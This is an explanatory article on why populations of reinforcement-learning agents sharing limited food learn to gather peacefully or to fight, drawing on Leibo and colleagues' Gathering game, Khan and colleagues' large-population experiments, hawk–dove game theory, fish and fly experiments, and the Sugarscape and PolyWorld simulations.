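# Fighting and food-gathering in large populations of learning agents

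## Background: learning agents that share limited food

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Engineers use it for warehouse robots, driving and board games. Some researchers also use it to study social behaviour. They put agents in a simulated world with limited food, let them attack one another, and record what they learn. Some populations learn to gather food peacefully, and others learn to fight. Since 2017 the experiments have grown from two agents to tens of thousands. It is still not obvious why the outcomes differ. Fighting might depend on the number of agents, how crowded they are, how much food there is for each, or how the designers set the rewards.

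Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, tested learning agents on a grid with 160 pieces of food at the centre. At each step an agent can move to one of twelve nearby cells, stay where it is, turn left or right, or attack one of the eight cells around it. It observes only the nearby part of the grid and a few facts such as its position and last action. An agent gains 5 points for eating a piece of food, and loses 1 for dying and 0.01 for every step. It loses 0.1 points for attacking alone but gains 1 for attacking as part of a group. A run lasts 200 steps. An agent can go straight to the food or first kill rivals that would otherwise eat it. Khan and colleagues reported little or no killing among 230 agents and a good deal among 630. The larger population also had less food per agent, and group attacks were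 rewarded in both populations, so the result alone does not show what caused the fighting.

### How an agent learns from reward

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines reinforcement learning as learning, through repeated interaction with an environment, to solve problems that require a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most of the work on food and fighting, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An episode is one run from the starting state to the end. The agent is never told which action would have been right, so it must learn from the rewards alone, and these may arrive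 long after the actions that led to them.

The quantity that learning tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of its full value when γ = 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ = 0.9. Albrecht and colleagues give an equivalent interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops after each step.

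The discount factor γ matters for fighting because an attack tends to lose points now and gain them later. Suppose that a lone attack in the world above loses 0.1 points and secures one extra piece of food worth 5 points after a delay of *k* steps. Leaving aside the risk of a counter-attack, the attack raises the return if 5γ^*k* is greater than 0.1. At γ = 0.99, that holds for delays of up to 389 steps, which is longer than the episode. At γ = 0.9, it holds only up to 37 steps. The designers set the discount factor as part of the agents' goal, so their choice can make an attack worthwhile or pointless in the same world with the same number of agents.

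How does the policy improve? In Q-learning, one common method, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a*) of the return it will get if it takes action *a* on observation *o*. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *o′* is the next observation, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse things went than estimated. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to discover what the other actions lead to. Policy-gradient methods, which Khan and colleagues used, adjust the policy network directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

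### Learning while the others learn

The standard description of a world with several agents is a Markov game, which Albrecht and colleagues call a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the agents. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. A *partially observable* Markov game also has an observation function, which determines what each agent can see of the state. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-agent apple-gathering game in which each agent sees a window of 16 by 21 squares that lies mostly ahead of it. The agent's policy depends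 only on the current window, so it does not remember a rival that has left the window.

From the point of view of a single agent *i*, the other agents' policies are part of how the world works. Albrecht and colleagues write the transition function that this agent in effect faces as

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \propto \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone else and π*ⱼ* for the policy of agent *j*. The rules *T* never change. But the policies π*ⱼ* change whenever the others learn something, and *Tᵢ* changes with them. Early in training, for example, an agent may find that a cell next to the food is a safe place to stand, since its neighbours act almost at random and seldom hit anything. Once the neighbours have learned to attack, the same cell can be fatal. The agent's estimates are now out of date, it learns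 something new, and that in turn makes the neighbours' estimates out of date. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy for a lone agent do not carry over, and Albrecht and colleagues cite an idealised analysis in which two Q-learners in a simple game with two actions each can behave chaotically and never settle.

When the process does settle, it may not settle on the best outcome. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 points each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 2 or 3 points whatever the other does. Against a partner that acts at random, the stag is worth 2 points on average and the hare 2.5. Both learners therefore drift towards the hare early on, which gives each more reason to keep choosing it. Something similar could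 plausibly happen around food if random attacks early in training teach agents to attack first. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a world produces, and several runs from different random starts are much better.

Large populations are difficult to handle because each added agent multiplies the number of possible combinations of actions. Each agent in the world of Khan and colleagues has 23 possible actions, so a hundred agents have 23¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 137 digits and far too many for any method to try. Albrecht and colleagues note that experiments across the field still commonly use between two and ten agents. Work with hundreds or thousands depends on some way of avoiding a search through every combination.

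### One policy or many, and whose reward counts

Independent learning is the simplest approach. Each agent has its own policy, learns from its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues trained their agents this way, with a separate network for each. They did not regard the resulting non-stationarity as a defect because they wanted to find out what social effects a given learning rule produces, not to design a better rule.

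With parameter sharing, by contrast, all the agents use one policy network, which is trained on the experience of all of them. The method suits large populations because five hundred agents supply five hundred experiences per step to a single network. The agents can still act differently, since the network gives different actions for different observations, but the method assumes that one policy can serve every agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes parameter sharing as efficient for agents of the same kind but prone to fail where they need different roles.

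Whether agents share one network or use separate ones can change how a population behaves even when the payoffs stay the same. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In this game each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. When all 900 agents shared one network, cooperation collapsed as the amount of random exploration in training rose. The collapse was consistently milder when Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups and gave each group its own network. The experiment has no food or deaths, so it provides little evidence about fighting. But when a large population with a shared network behaves worse than a small one with separate networks,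 the difference could come from the sharing as well as the size.

The designer also chooses whose reward the learning should increase. Each agent can learn to increase its own return (individual reward) or the total return of all agents (summed reward). Albrecht and colleagues describe a drawback of giving every agent the same collective reward. If three robots try to pick up an item and only two contribute, the third gets the same credit for its useless action.

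Summing the rewards has a more drastic effect on fighting over food. Khan and colleagues state their objective as the sum. On their list of rewards, the 160 pieces of food are worth 800 points to the population no matter who eats them, so an agent that kills a rival to get its share adds nothing to the total. Killing rivals for food makes sense only if the killer's own return counts separately. The bonus for joint attacks does add to the total, because two agents that attack a third together bring in 2 points with each joint attack, and the population loses 1 point only once, if the victim dies. Their algorithm still introduces some self-interest, because before each update of the common policy every agent takes a few steps to improve its own return while the others keep the old policy.

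### What "more agents" can mean

A researcher who adds agents to a world may be changing the population size, the density and the food per agent all at once. Population size is the number of agents in the world at the same time. Density is that number divided by the area. Food per agent is the amount of food divided by the number of agents or, where food grows back, the rate at which it appears divided by that number. Take a world of 10,000 cells with 100 agents and 200 pieces of food, and change it in various ways:

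| Change | Agents | Cells | Food | Density | Food per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Double agents, cells and food | 200 | 20,000 | 400 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Double agents only | 200 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Double agents and food | 200 | 10,000 | 400 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Double agents and cells | 200 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Halve cells only | 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 2 |
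| Halve food only | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

Doubling everything changes only the population size. The easiest experiment is to double only the agents, but this changes all three quantities, so any of them could explain an increase in fighting.

If food and agents are scattered evenly, an agent with a limited view can hardly tell the first two rows of the table apart, because it sees the same number of neighbours and the same amount of food in both. Population size itself could then have only indirect effects, for example because a shared network receives more experience or because a smaller share of agents live near an edge. Density and food per agent, on the other hand, change what each agent meets from step to step. These two are hard to separate completely, because food per cell equals density multiplied by food per agent. If a researcher doubles the density and keeps food per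 agent constant, food per cell also doubles and agents have less far to walk. A central pile of food, as in the world of Khan and colleagues, adds another complication, because a larger map puts the outermost agents farther from the food.

Studies of other tasks show both practices. *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026), a simulation of agents that choose how much effort to put into competing for resources, treats the number of agents and the population density as one variable. On a lattice of fixed size they are indeed the same thing. Competition intensified as the number rose, but the design cannot show whether numbers or crowding did it. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied the two separately, on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells and at densities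 from about 0.03 to 0.5. The agents had to reach a single goal, and an episode counted as a success only if all of them arrived. Success fell as density rose. It also fell on larger grids at constant density, where the lowest density means 2 agents on the smallest grid and 32 on the largest. That looks like an effect of population size, though a larger grid also means a longer walk, and 32 agents have more chances than 2 to include one that fails. (Despite the title, Yamaguchi's agents share one network, with a label that tells it which agent is acting.)

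*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) also provides evidence for treating the resource per agent as a separate variable. In it, agents repeatedly decide whether to try for a shared resource of limited capacity. Whether more sophisticated agents did better or worse as a group depended on the ratio of that capacity to the population.

### Counting aggression, and the word "emergent"

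In this literature, aggression means actions that damage another agent or remove it from the world, whatever the reason for them. Leibo and colleagues measured it by counting how often an agent fired a beam that can temporarily knock the other out of the game, then dividing by the time both were in play. Other researchers count deaths or survivors. These measures can give different results, since an agent that fires constantly and misses would have a high firing rate but cause no deaths.

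Exploration and crowding can both produce attacks that look like learned aggression but are not. The agents in Leibo and colleagues' study had eight actions and still acted at random on a tenth of their steps at the end of training. If that randomness stays on during measurement, even a perfectly peaceful policy fires on a little over 1 per cent of steps. Crowding matters because it puts more victims within reach. Agents scattered at random over a grid at a density of 0.01 have on average 0.08 others in the eight cells around them, and at 0.02 they have 0.16, so the same policy of attacking blindly will hit twice as many victims in the denser world. Attacks per encounter, where a study reports them, are more informative here than attacks per step.

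Many of these papers describe the fighting they observe as emergent. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a property as emergent if checking the agents' policies one by one gives a different answer from checking the agents together. In one of its test worlds, two agents must change rooms through the same narrow gap. Each has a route that is sensible when it is alone but causes trouble when both set off. For learned behaviour, the definition also needs to require that the designers neither programmed the behaviour nor directly rewarded it. Otherwise "emergent" would cover an agent that does what it gets points for.

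The beam in the apple game meets this condition. Neither agent gains or loses points when a beam hits, so the only reason to use it is that a rival out of play eats no apples. The group attacks in the world of Khan and colleagues do not meet it, because each attack earns a point by itself. Two agents with no food in sight would still earn a point each for attacking a third. Other features of these attacks may still be emergent, such as where on the map they happen or at what population they become common, since the rewards specify neither.

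## Before 2017: what theory and early simulations predicted about fighting over food

Long before anyone trained agents to compete for food, biologists asked why animals so often compete without seriously hurting one another. Their explanations depend on what each individual gains and loses, so they apply fairly easily to an agent that learns from its own reward. Although evolution and learning are different processes, both tend to favour the behaviour that does best against what others currently do.

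### Hawks and doves

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why some animals hold back in fights, such as snakes that wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that restraint protects the species. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups could account for it, and looked for a benefit to the individual. They simulated contests in which two animals take turns choosing to fight harmlessly, fight dangerously or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and loses 2 for each scratch. If it avoids serious injury, it also gains up to 20 points for the time it saves in a short contest.

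"The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973) simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Hawk, which always fights dangerously, averaged 80 points against Mouse, which retreats from any dangerous move, but averaged a loss of 19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse gained an average of 19.5 against Hawk because it got away quickly and unhurt. A Mouse in a population of Hawks therefore does better than its neighbours, so all-out fighting cannot last. The strategy that held up best was Retaliator, which fights harmlessly until the opponent does something dangerous and then hits back.

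A strategy *I* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *J*, either *E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), or the two are equal and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*), where *E*(*J*, *I*) is the average payoff of *J* against *I*. A rare newcomer then cannot spread. Strictly, Retaliator is a borderline case, because a Mouse among Retaliators earns the same 29 points as they do and can drift in.

The restraint depends on the payoffs. Maynard Smith and Price noted that Hawk becomes stable if a dangerous move injures 90 per cent of the time, because the first to strike then usually wins. Hawk also does best if retreating unhurt is as bad as being seriously injured, as it would be for an animal that gets only one fight in its life. An agent that will starve without the next piece of food is in a similar position.

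The 1973 paper has no doves in it. Maynard Smith later cut the model down to two strategies, and a review of his book in the London Review of Books, *Evolution and Theory of Games*, gives the rules: a hawk fights dangerously, while a dove fights only in a ritual way and retreats from a hawk. Let *V* be the value of the food and *C* the cost of an injury. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning the food or getting hurt, and two doves each get half the food on average. The University of Kentucky's *Hawks & Doves* has the resulting payoffs:

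| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| Dove | 0 | *V*/2 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$W_H = p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)\,V, \qquad W_D = (1-p)\,\frac{V}{2}$$

and the difference between them simplifies to

$$W_H - W_D = \frac{V - pC}{2}$$

Hawks do better than doves when *p* is below *V*/*C* and worse when it is above, so the population moves towards *p* = *V*/*C* from either side. If the benefit of the food outweighs the harm of an injury, hawks always do better and everyone ends up fighting.

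Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* works through the case *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, where the stable share is 20 per cent hawks. A hawk then averages 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 points per encounter, and a dove averages 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If all were doves, each would average 1 point, so the game is a mild social dilemma. Doubling the value of the food doubles the stable share of hawks to 40 per cent.

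The predicted share of hawks, *V*/*C*, does not depend on the number of animals. Two hawks meet in (*V*/*C*)² of encounters, or 4 per cent in this example, whether the population is 100 or 100,000. Crowding increases the number of encounters but not the proportion that lead to fights. Food per agent matters only through *V*, since a meal is worth more to a hungry animal. A hawk share of 20 per cent can mean that a fifth of the animals always fight, or that every animal fights a fifth of the time. Learning agents with separate networks could reach either outcome. Agents that share one network would have to randomise or act on differences in what they observe.

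When a fight cannot injure either animal, Maynard Smith and Price reasoned, the one willing to carry on longest wins. No fixed limit on how long to carry on is stable, because a rival with a slightly higher limit always wins. The stable strategy is to draw a limit at random from an exponential distribution whose mean is the value of the food. Two animals that do this each use effort worth half the food on average, so together they waste effort worth as much as the food.

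### When food is worth guarding

An animal guarding a pile of food may have to keep off many rivals, whereas a hawk in the hawk-dove game meets one rival over one item. In 1964, Brown argued in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* that birds evolve to defend only what is "economically defendable", meaning that the gain exceeds the time, energy and risk of keeping others away. Brandt's cormorants feed at sea, where no bird could keep the others off, so they defend only a small area around the nest, however scarce fish may be. Male sage grouse could guard a food supply, but they have plenty of food in the breeding season and would gain nothing by guarding it. Brown expected aggression to become more valuable as population density rose and less valuable as food became more plentiful, provided that the food remained defendable.

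That proviso can turn the rise into a fall. Brown left the argument in words, but a little arithmetic makes it concrete. Suppose *n* animals can reach a patch that yields *F* units of food a day. If they share it equally, each gets *F*/*n*. An animal that guards the patch gets all of *F* but spends *c* units driving off each of the other *n* − 1. The advantage of guarding over sharing is

$$F - c(n-1) - \frac{F}{n} = (n-1)\left(\frac{F}{n} - c\right)$$

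so guarding pays only as long as the food per animal, *F*/*n*, exceeds the cost of repelling one rival. With *F* = 16 and *c* = 1:

| Animals at the patch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of guarding | 0 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | −3.8 |

The advantage of guarding is greatest at *n* = √(*F*/*c*). If repelling each rival takes 4 units, the advantage peaks at two animals and disappears at four. Because *n* counts only the animals that come to the patch, it tracks density more closely than population size. The formula also leaves out appetite. When there is enough food for every animal to eat its fill, an animal gains nothing by keeping the others away, which gives it a second reason not to fight.

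### Animals with more or less food to fight over

Grant, Levitt and Gaboury (2000), in *Competitor-to-resource ratio, a general formulation of operational sex ratio*, defined the competitor-to-resource ratio as the number of potential competitors divided by the number of resource units. For food, this is the inverse of food per agent, so a ratio of 2 means half an item each. In their experiment, male Japanese medaka, a small fish, competed for either food items or females. The experimenters varied both the number of males and the number of items to produce ratios from 0.5 to 8. Aggression per fish was low at ratios under 1, peaked at about 2 and then declined. Food and females produced similar curves.

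The number of males also had a separate effect. At a given ratio, fish in larger groups attacked less. This result comes closer than any other in the fish experiments to separating the effect of group size from that of food per head, although a larger group in a tank of the same size is also denser.

A peak near 2 also appears in other species, at least when they compete for mates. Weir, Grant and Hutchings (2011), in *The Influence of Operational Sex Ratio on the Intensity of Competition*, pooled 27 studies of 19 species and found that aggression rose until there were 1.99 competitors per available mate, then fell. They attribute the fall to the growing disadvantages of competing as the number of rivals increases.

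Varying the food while keeping the number of animals fixed is a cleaner test of scarcity. In *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, Toobaie and Grant put groups of 12 young rainbow trout in artificial streams about 1.9 metres long. They fed each group one of six daily rations, from 0.62 to 20 per cent of the fish's body weight, for a week, with five groups per ration. On the last day they watched each fish for 15 minutes. Aggression was highest at the 5 per cent ration, averaging 130 charges, chases and nips per group. It fell to about 45 at the lowest ration and at the two highest, where the fish left food uneaten. The share of fish that attacked at all rose from around 40 per cent at the extremes to 60–70 per cent at the middle rations.

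The 5 per cent ration is roughly the most that young trout usually find in the wild, so over the natural range more food went with more fighting. Toobaie and Grant could not rule out that the fish fought more because they intruded on one another's territories more often, and a count of attacks per intrusion would have helped. Fruit flies show the same rise and fall. *How Food Controls Aggression in Drosophila* reports experiments in which pairs of males were given food patches of different sizes. Fighting increased with patch area up to 707 square millimetres and decreased on larger patches. There were always two flies, so their number cannot explain the decrease.

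In *Influence of food abundance on competitive aggression in juvenile convict cichlids*, Grant, Girard and colleagues (2002) varied the amount of food in short-lived patches for these small freshwater fish. Toobaie and Grant count the result among the few clear cases in which aggression rises and then falls as food becomes more abundant. Goldberg and colleagues (2001) describe a 1994 experiment in which dominant cichlids became more aggressive and took a larger share of the food when it appeared in more predictable places. Brown's theory implies this, since an animal can guard a fixed spot with less effort than a moving one.

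The curve does not appear in every experiment. In *Competition for food in 2 populations of a wild-caught fish* (2018), Chuard, Brown and Grant gave groups of four guppies five, three or one food patches, which are ratios of 0.8, 1.3 and 4 fish per patch. They tested 1,440 fish, with 30 groups for each combination of ratio, sex and home river. The ratio had no detectable effect on aggression, though none of the three ratios was close to 2. One plausible reason is that every patch had room for all four fish and enough food for the whole trial, so counting patches may have exaggerated how scarce the food was. The same problem arises in simulations, where researchers must decide whether a "unit" of food is an item, a pile or a spot where food grows back.

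### Sugarscape and PolyWorld

By the 1990s researchers could also simulate whole populations and watch them compete. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described the best-known of these simulations, Sugarscape, in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Agents live on a grid where sugar grows. Each has a fixed range of vision and a metabolism, the amount of sugar it burns as it moves. In the basic version, an agent looks around, goes to the spot with the most sugar and eats it.

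Combat replaces this with a longer rule, which works as follows in *Sugar Scapes* (2024), a set of notes on the book. Each agent belongs to a tribe. At its turn the agent:

1. looks along the four directions of the grid as far as it can see;
2. rules out sites that hold members of its own tribe, or members of another tribe who are richer than itself;
3. values each remaining site at the sugar there plus, if someone occupies it, the occupant's wealth or a cap α, whichever is smaller;
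4. rules out sites where it would be open to retaliation;
5. moves to the nearest of the most valuable sites and collects what is there, which kills any occupant.

For example, an agent might see an empty site with 4 units of sugar and an enemy poorer than itself, who holds 7 units and stands on a site with 1. If α is 2, the enemy's site is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and the agent goes to the empty one. If α is 10, the enemy's site is worth 1 + 7 = 8, and the agent attacks. The number of agents, the crowding and the food are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from Epstein and Axtell's choice of α.

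George Mason University's description of the book lists combat among the behaviours that "emerge" from simple local rules. The pattern of battles across the map does, but the decision to attack does not, because the rule prescribes it. No agent in Sugarscape can discover that fighting pays or give it up when it stops paying. (Much later, researchers put language models into similar worlds in place of the fixed rules.)

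PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger developed at Apple Computer in the early 1990s, specified less in advance. The main paper on it, Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, appeared in a 1994 proceedings volume. The organisms live on a flat plane where food grows at random. According to Apple Computer's description, the program draws the scene from each organism's point of view and feeds the picture to its neural network, much as light falls on a retina. The network learns during life by the Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. There is no reward signal. Organisms that eat enough and find mates leave offspring, and the others die out.

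Yaeger programmed the actions in PolyWorld. A few neurons in every organism trigger fixed behaviours that include eating, mating, fighting, moving and turning (Ars Electronica, 1993). The wiring behind those neurons evolved, because the genes set the number and size of the groups of neurons and how densely they connect. An organism could therefore be born with a fighting neuron and hardly ever use it. Fighting could also provide food. In *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's collection of recordings, one agent catches and kills another, then eats part of the block of food that its victim turns into. A killer gains a meal as well as losing a rival. More organisms therefore mean more potential food, which the models of Brown and of Maynard Smith and Price don't allow for.

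### Predictions for learning agents

In the hawk–dove game, the attack rate per encounter should depend on how valuable the food is and how harmful an injury is. Enlarging the map, the population and the food supply together should therefore leave the rate unchanged. Increasing the penalty for being hit should lower it, and making agents hungrier should raise it. The model does not cover worlds with a bonus for attacking, such as Khan and colleagues' world.

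Based on the animal experiments, aggression per agent should peak at around two agents per food item. A comparison of only two populations could therefore show more fighting, less or no change, depending on their ratios of agents to food. Khan and colleagues started populations of 230 and 630 agents with 160 pieces of food, or about 1.4 and 3.9 agents per piece, which are on opposite sides of the medaka peak. Seeing the curve requires testing at least three or four ratios. Aggression might also peak at a higher ratio in simulated agents than in fish, because an agent that kills a rival spends effort on it only once, while a trout has to chase the same intruder repeatedly.

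Killing should benefit the killer less in a large population if all agents draw equally on one food supply. Removing one of *n* agents raises each survivor's share of *F* pieces of food from *F*/*n* to *F*/(*n* − 1). With two agents and four pieces, the killer's share rises from 2 to 4. With 100 agents and 200 pieces, it rises from 2 to about 2.02, and the other 98 survivors gain as much without taking any risk. In a large population, attacks over food should therefore be worthwhile mainly at close range, when the victim was about to eat something that the attacker can reach first. Such attacks should be more common when food is in a few fixed piles than when the same amount is scattered at random.

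## 2017: Two learning agents competing for apples

Brown, Maynard Smith and Price worked out when an individual should benefit from fighting over food, but they did not show that one starting with no knowledge would discover this by trial and error. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind in London tested this with two learning agents in a game called Gathering. The food supply can change while the number of agents stays fixed. This makes the game a cleaner test of scarcity than Khan and colleagues' comparison of 230 agents with 630, though it cannot show the effects of larger populations.

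### The Gathering game

Gathering takes place on a small grid with a patch of apples. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam remove the rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so an attacker loses only the time it takes to line up the shot and benefits only by having the apples to itself for a while.

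Each agent learned by Q-learning, using its own neural network (a deep Q-network) to estimate the value of its actions. The network took in a coloured picture of the squares in view, with the agent itself in blue and its rival in red, and produced eight estimates, one for each action. It was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The agent stored its most recent 100,000 steps of experience and corrected its estimates on random samples of them. It acted entirely at random at first and less so as training went on. The discount factor was 0.99.

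An episode lasted 1,000 steps and training lasted 40 million, which makes 40,000 episodes. (Big Think reported 40 million instances of playing the game, a thousand times too many.)

### How scarcity and removal time changed the fighting

Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, then compared how often the agents fired, which they call the beam-use rate. Agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and removal lasted long, and least when apples grew back fast and removal was short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the rate changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

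*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's blog post on the study, describes scarcity as a fall in the number of apples. The experiment varied how long apples took to regrow. With two agents on the same map, slower regrowth lowers both the food per agent and the food per cell, so the result cannot separate their effects.

Longer removal went with more firing, even though Leibo and colleagues call removal time the "conflict-cost" and a more harmful injury means fewer hawks in the hawk–dove game. Removal is both the winner's prize and the loser's injury, so a longer removal raises both *V* and *C* in hawk–dove terms. To test the injury alone, a designer could take points from an agent that gets hit without removing it from the game.

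Attack strength had a similar effect in a much larger world with evolved agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), halving attack damage made attacks much rarer, and the agents spent more time eating.

### An illustrative calculation: when does removing the rival pay?

The numbers in this example are invented, but the rules are those of Gathering. Suppose a patch has ten apples and one agent can collect at most one apple every two steps. Lining up two hits takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and the rival then stays out for 25 steps. If an apple takes *N* steps to grow back, the patch supplies up to *s* = 10/*N* apples per step. Write *c* for the most that one agent can collect per step, here 0.5. Two peaceful agents each get the smaller of *c* and *s*/2, and an agent alone gets the smaller of *c* and *s*. With *L*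 for the removal time and *a* for the aiming time, the net gain from an attack is

$$L\,[\min(c,s) - \min(c,s/2)] \;-\; a\,\min(c,s/2)$$

| Steps for an apple to grow back | 100 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per step when sharing | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Apples per step when alone | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra apples while the rival is out | 1.25 | 3.1 | 6.25 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
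| Apples missed while aiming | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Net gain | 0.75 | 1.9 | 3.75 | 1.6 | −2.1 | −5 |

Attacking is no longer worthwhile when apples grow back in fewer than 14 steps. At 10 steps it brings no gain at all, because each agent already collects apples as fast as it can and the rival takes none that the attacker could have used. Leibo and colleagues similarly found that where apples were most abundant, even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards did not learn to attack.

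When apples are so scarce that one agent could eat everything the patch supplies, *s* cancels out of the comparison. Attacking then gains apples whenever the rival is out for longer than it takes to aim, however little food there is. If removal lasted only 5 steps, attacking would lose apples in every column. Scarcity should therefore matter only when removal is long enough. Leibo and colleagues say this in one place, but elsewhere they report high aggression with scarce apples *or* long removal.

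The net gain in the table is largest at middle levels of scarcity, rather like the trout's attacks, whereas the published beam-use curves rise with scarcity. There are two likely reasons for the difference. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimate even if the margin is tiny, so a gain of 0.75 can produce as much firing as a gain of 3.75. The table also probably overstates how much an agent loses by aiming when food is scarce. At a regrowth time of 100 steps, a peaceful agent picks an apple every 20 steps and has 18 of those steps to spare, so it can aim while it waits. It can also fire at nothing, since it loses no points for a miss, and those shots would count as aggression in the beam-use rate. Counting removals as well as shots would help to distinguish them from real attacks.

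### The prisoner's dilemma inside the game

In a one-shot game with two choices, "cooperate" and "defect", four payoffs describe everything. *R* is what each player gets if both cooperate, and *P* what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T*, for temptation, and the other gets *S*, for sucker. The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

1. *R* > *P*, so both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
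2. *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. *T* > *R* (greed), or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

Three standard games differ in the last condition:

| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

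The hawk–dove game ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken when an injury costs more than the food is worth.

An agent in Gathering can defect only through hundreds of small decisions about where to walk and when to shoot, so Leibo and colleagues applied the terms "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies. A policy is cooperative if its aggressiveness falls below one threshold, defecting if it exceeds a higher one, and neither if it falls in between. They call a game a *sequential social dilemma* if, from some starting state, the long-run returns of such policies satisfy the four conditions.

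To estimate those returns, they:

1. took cooperative policies from training runs with plentiful apples and short removal, and defecting policies from runs with scarce apples and long removal;
2. drew one policy of each kind for each of the two players;
3. played the four possible pairings against each other for an episode and entered the returns in a two-by-two table;
4. repeated this with new draws until the averages settled.

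They did this for every combination of regrowth time and removal time. The result is an empirical payoff matrix for each combination.

Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, in which both greed and fear give an agent a reason to attack. The reason from greed is that an agent that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples for a while. The reason from fear is that a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets time alone with the apples. If it attacks too, the two usually end up removing each other in turn, so each gets some time alone.

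The illustrative patch reproduces this, assuming that an attacker attacks again as soon as its rival returns and that a peaceful agent keeps collecting at its usual rate. With a regrowth time of 20 steps, two peaceful agents collect 250 apples each over 1,000 steps. A lone attacker collects about 357 and its victim about 71, while two attackers that take turns being out collect about 179 each. The payoffs are therefore ordered *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a regrowth time of 10 steps, the figures become *R* = 500, *T* = 357, *P* = 179 and *S* = 143. Greed disappears because *T* is now below *R*, so an agent has no reason to attack a peaceful rival. A little fear remains, as in the Stag Hunt, because *P* is still above *S*, so an agent has a slight reason to shoot back at an aggressive rival.

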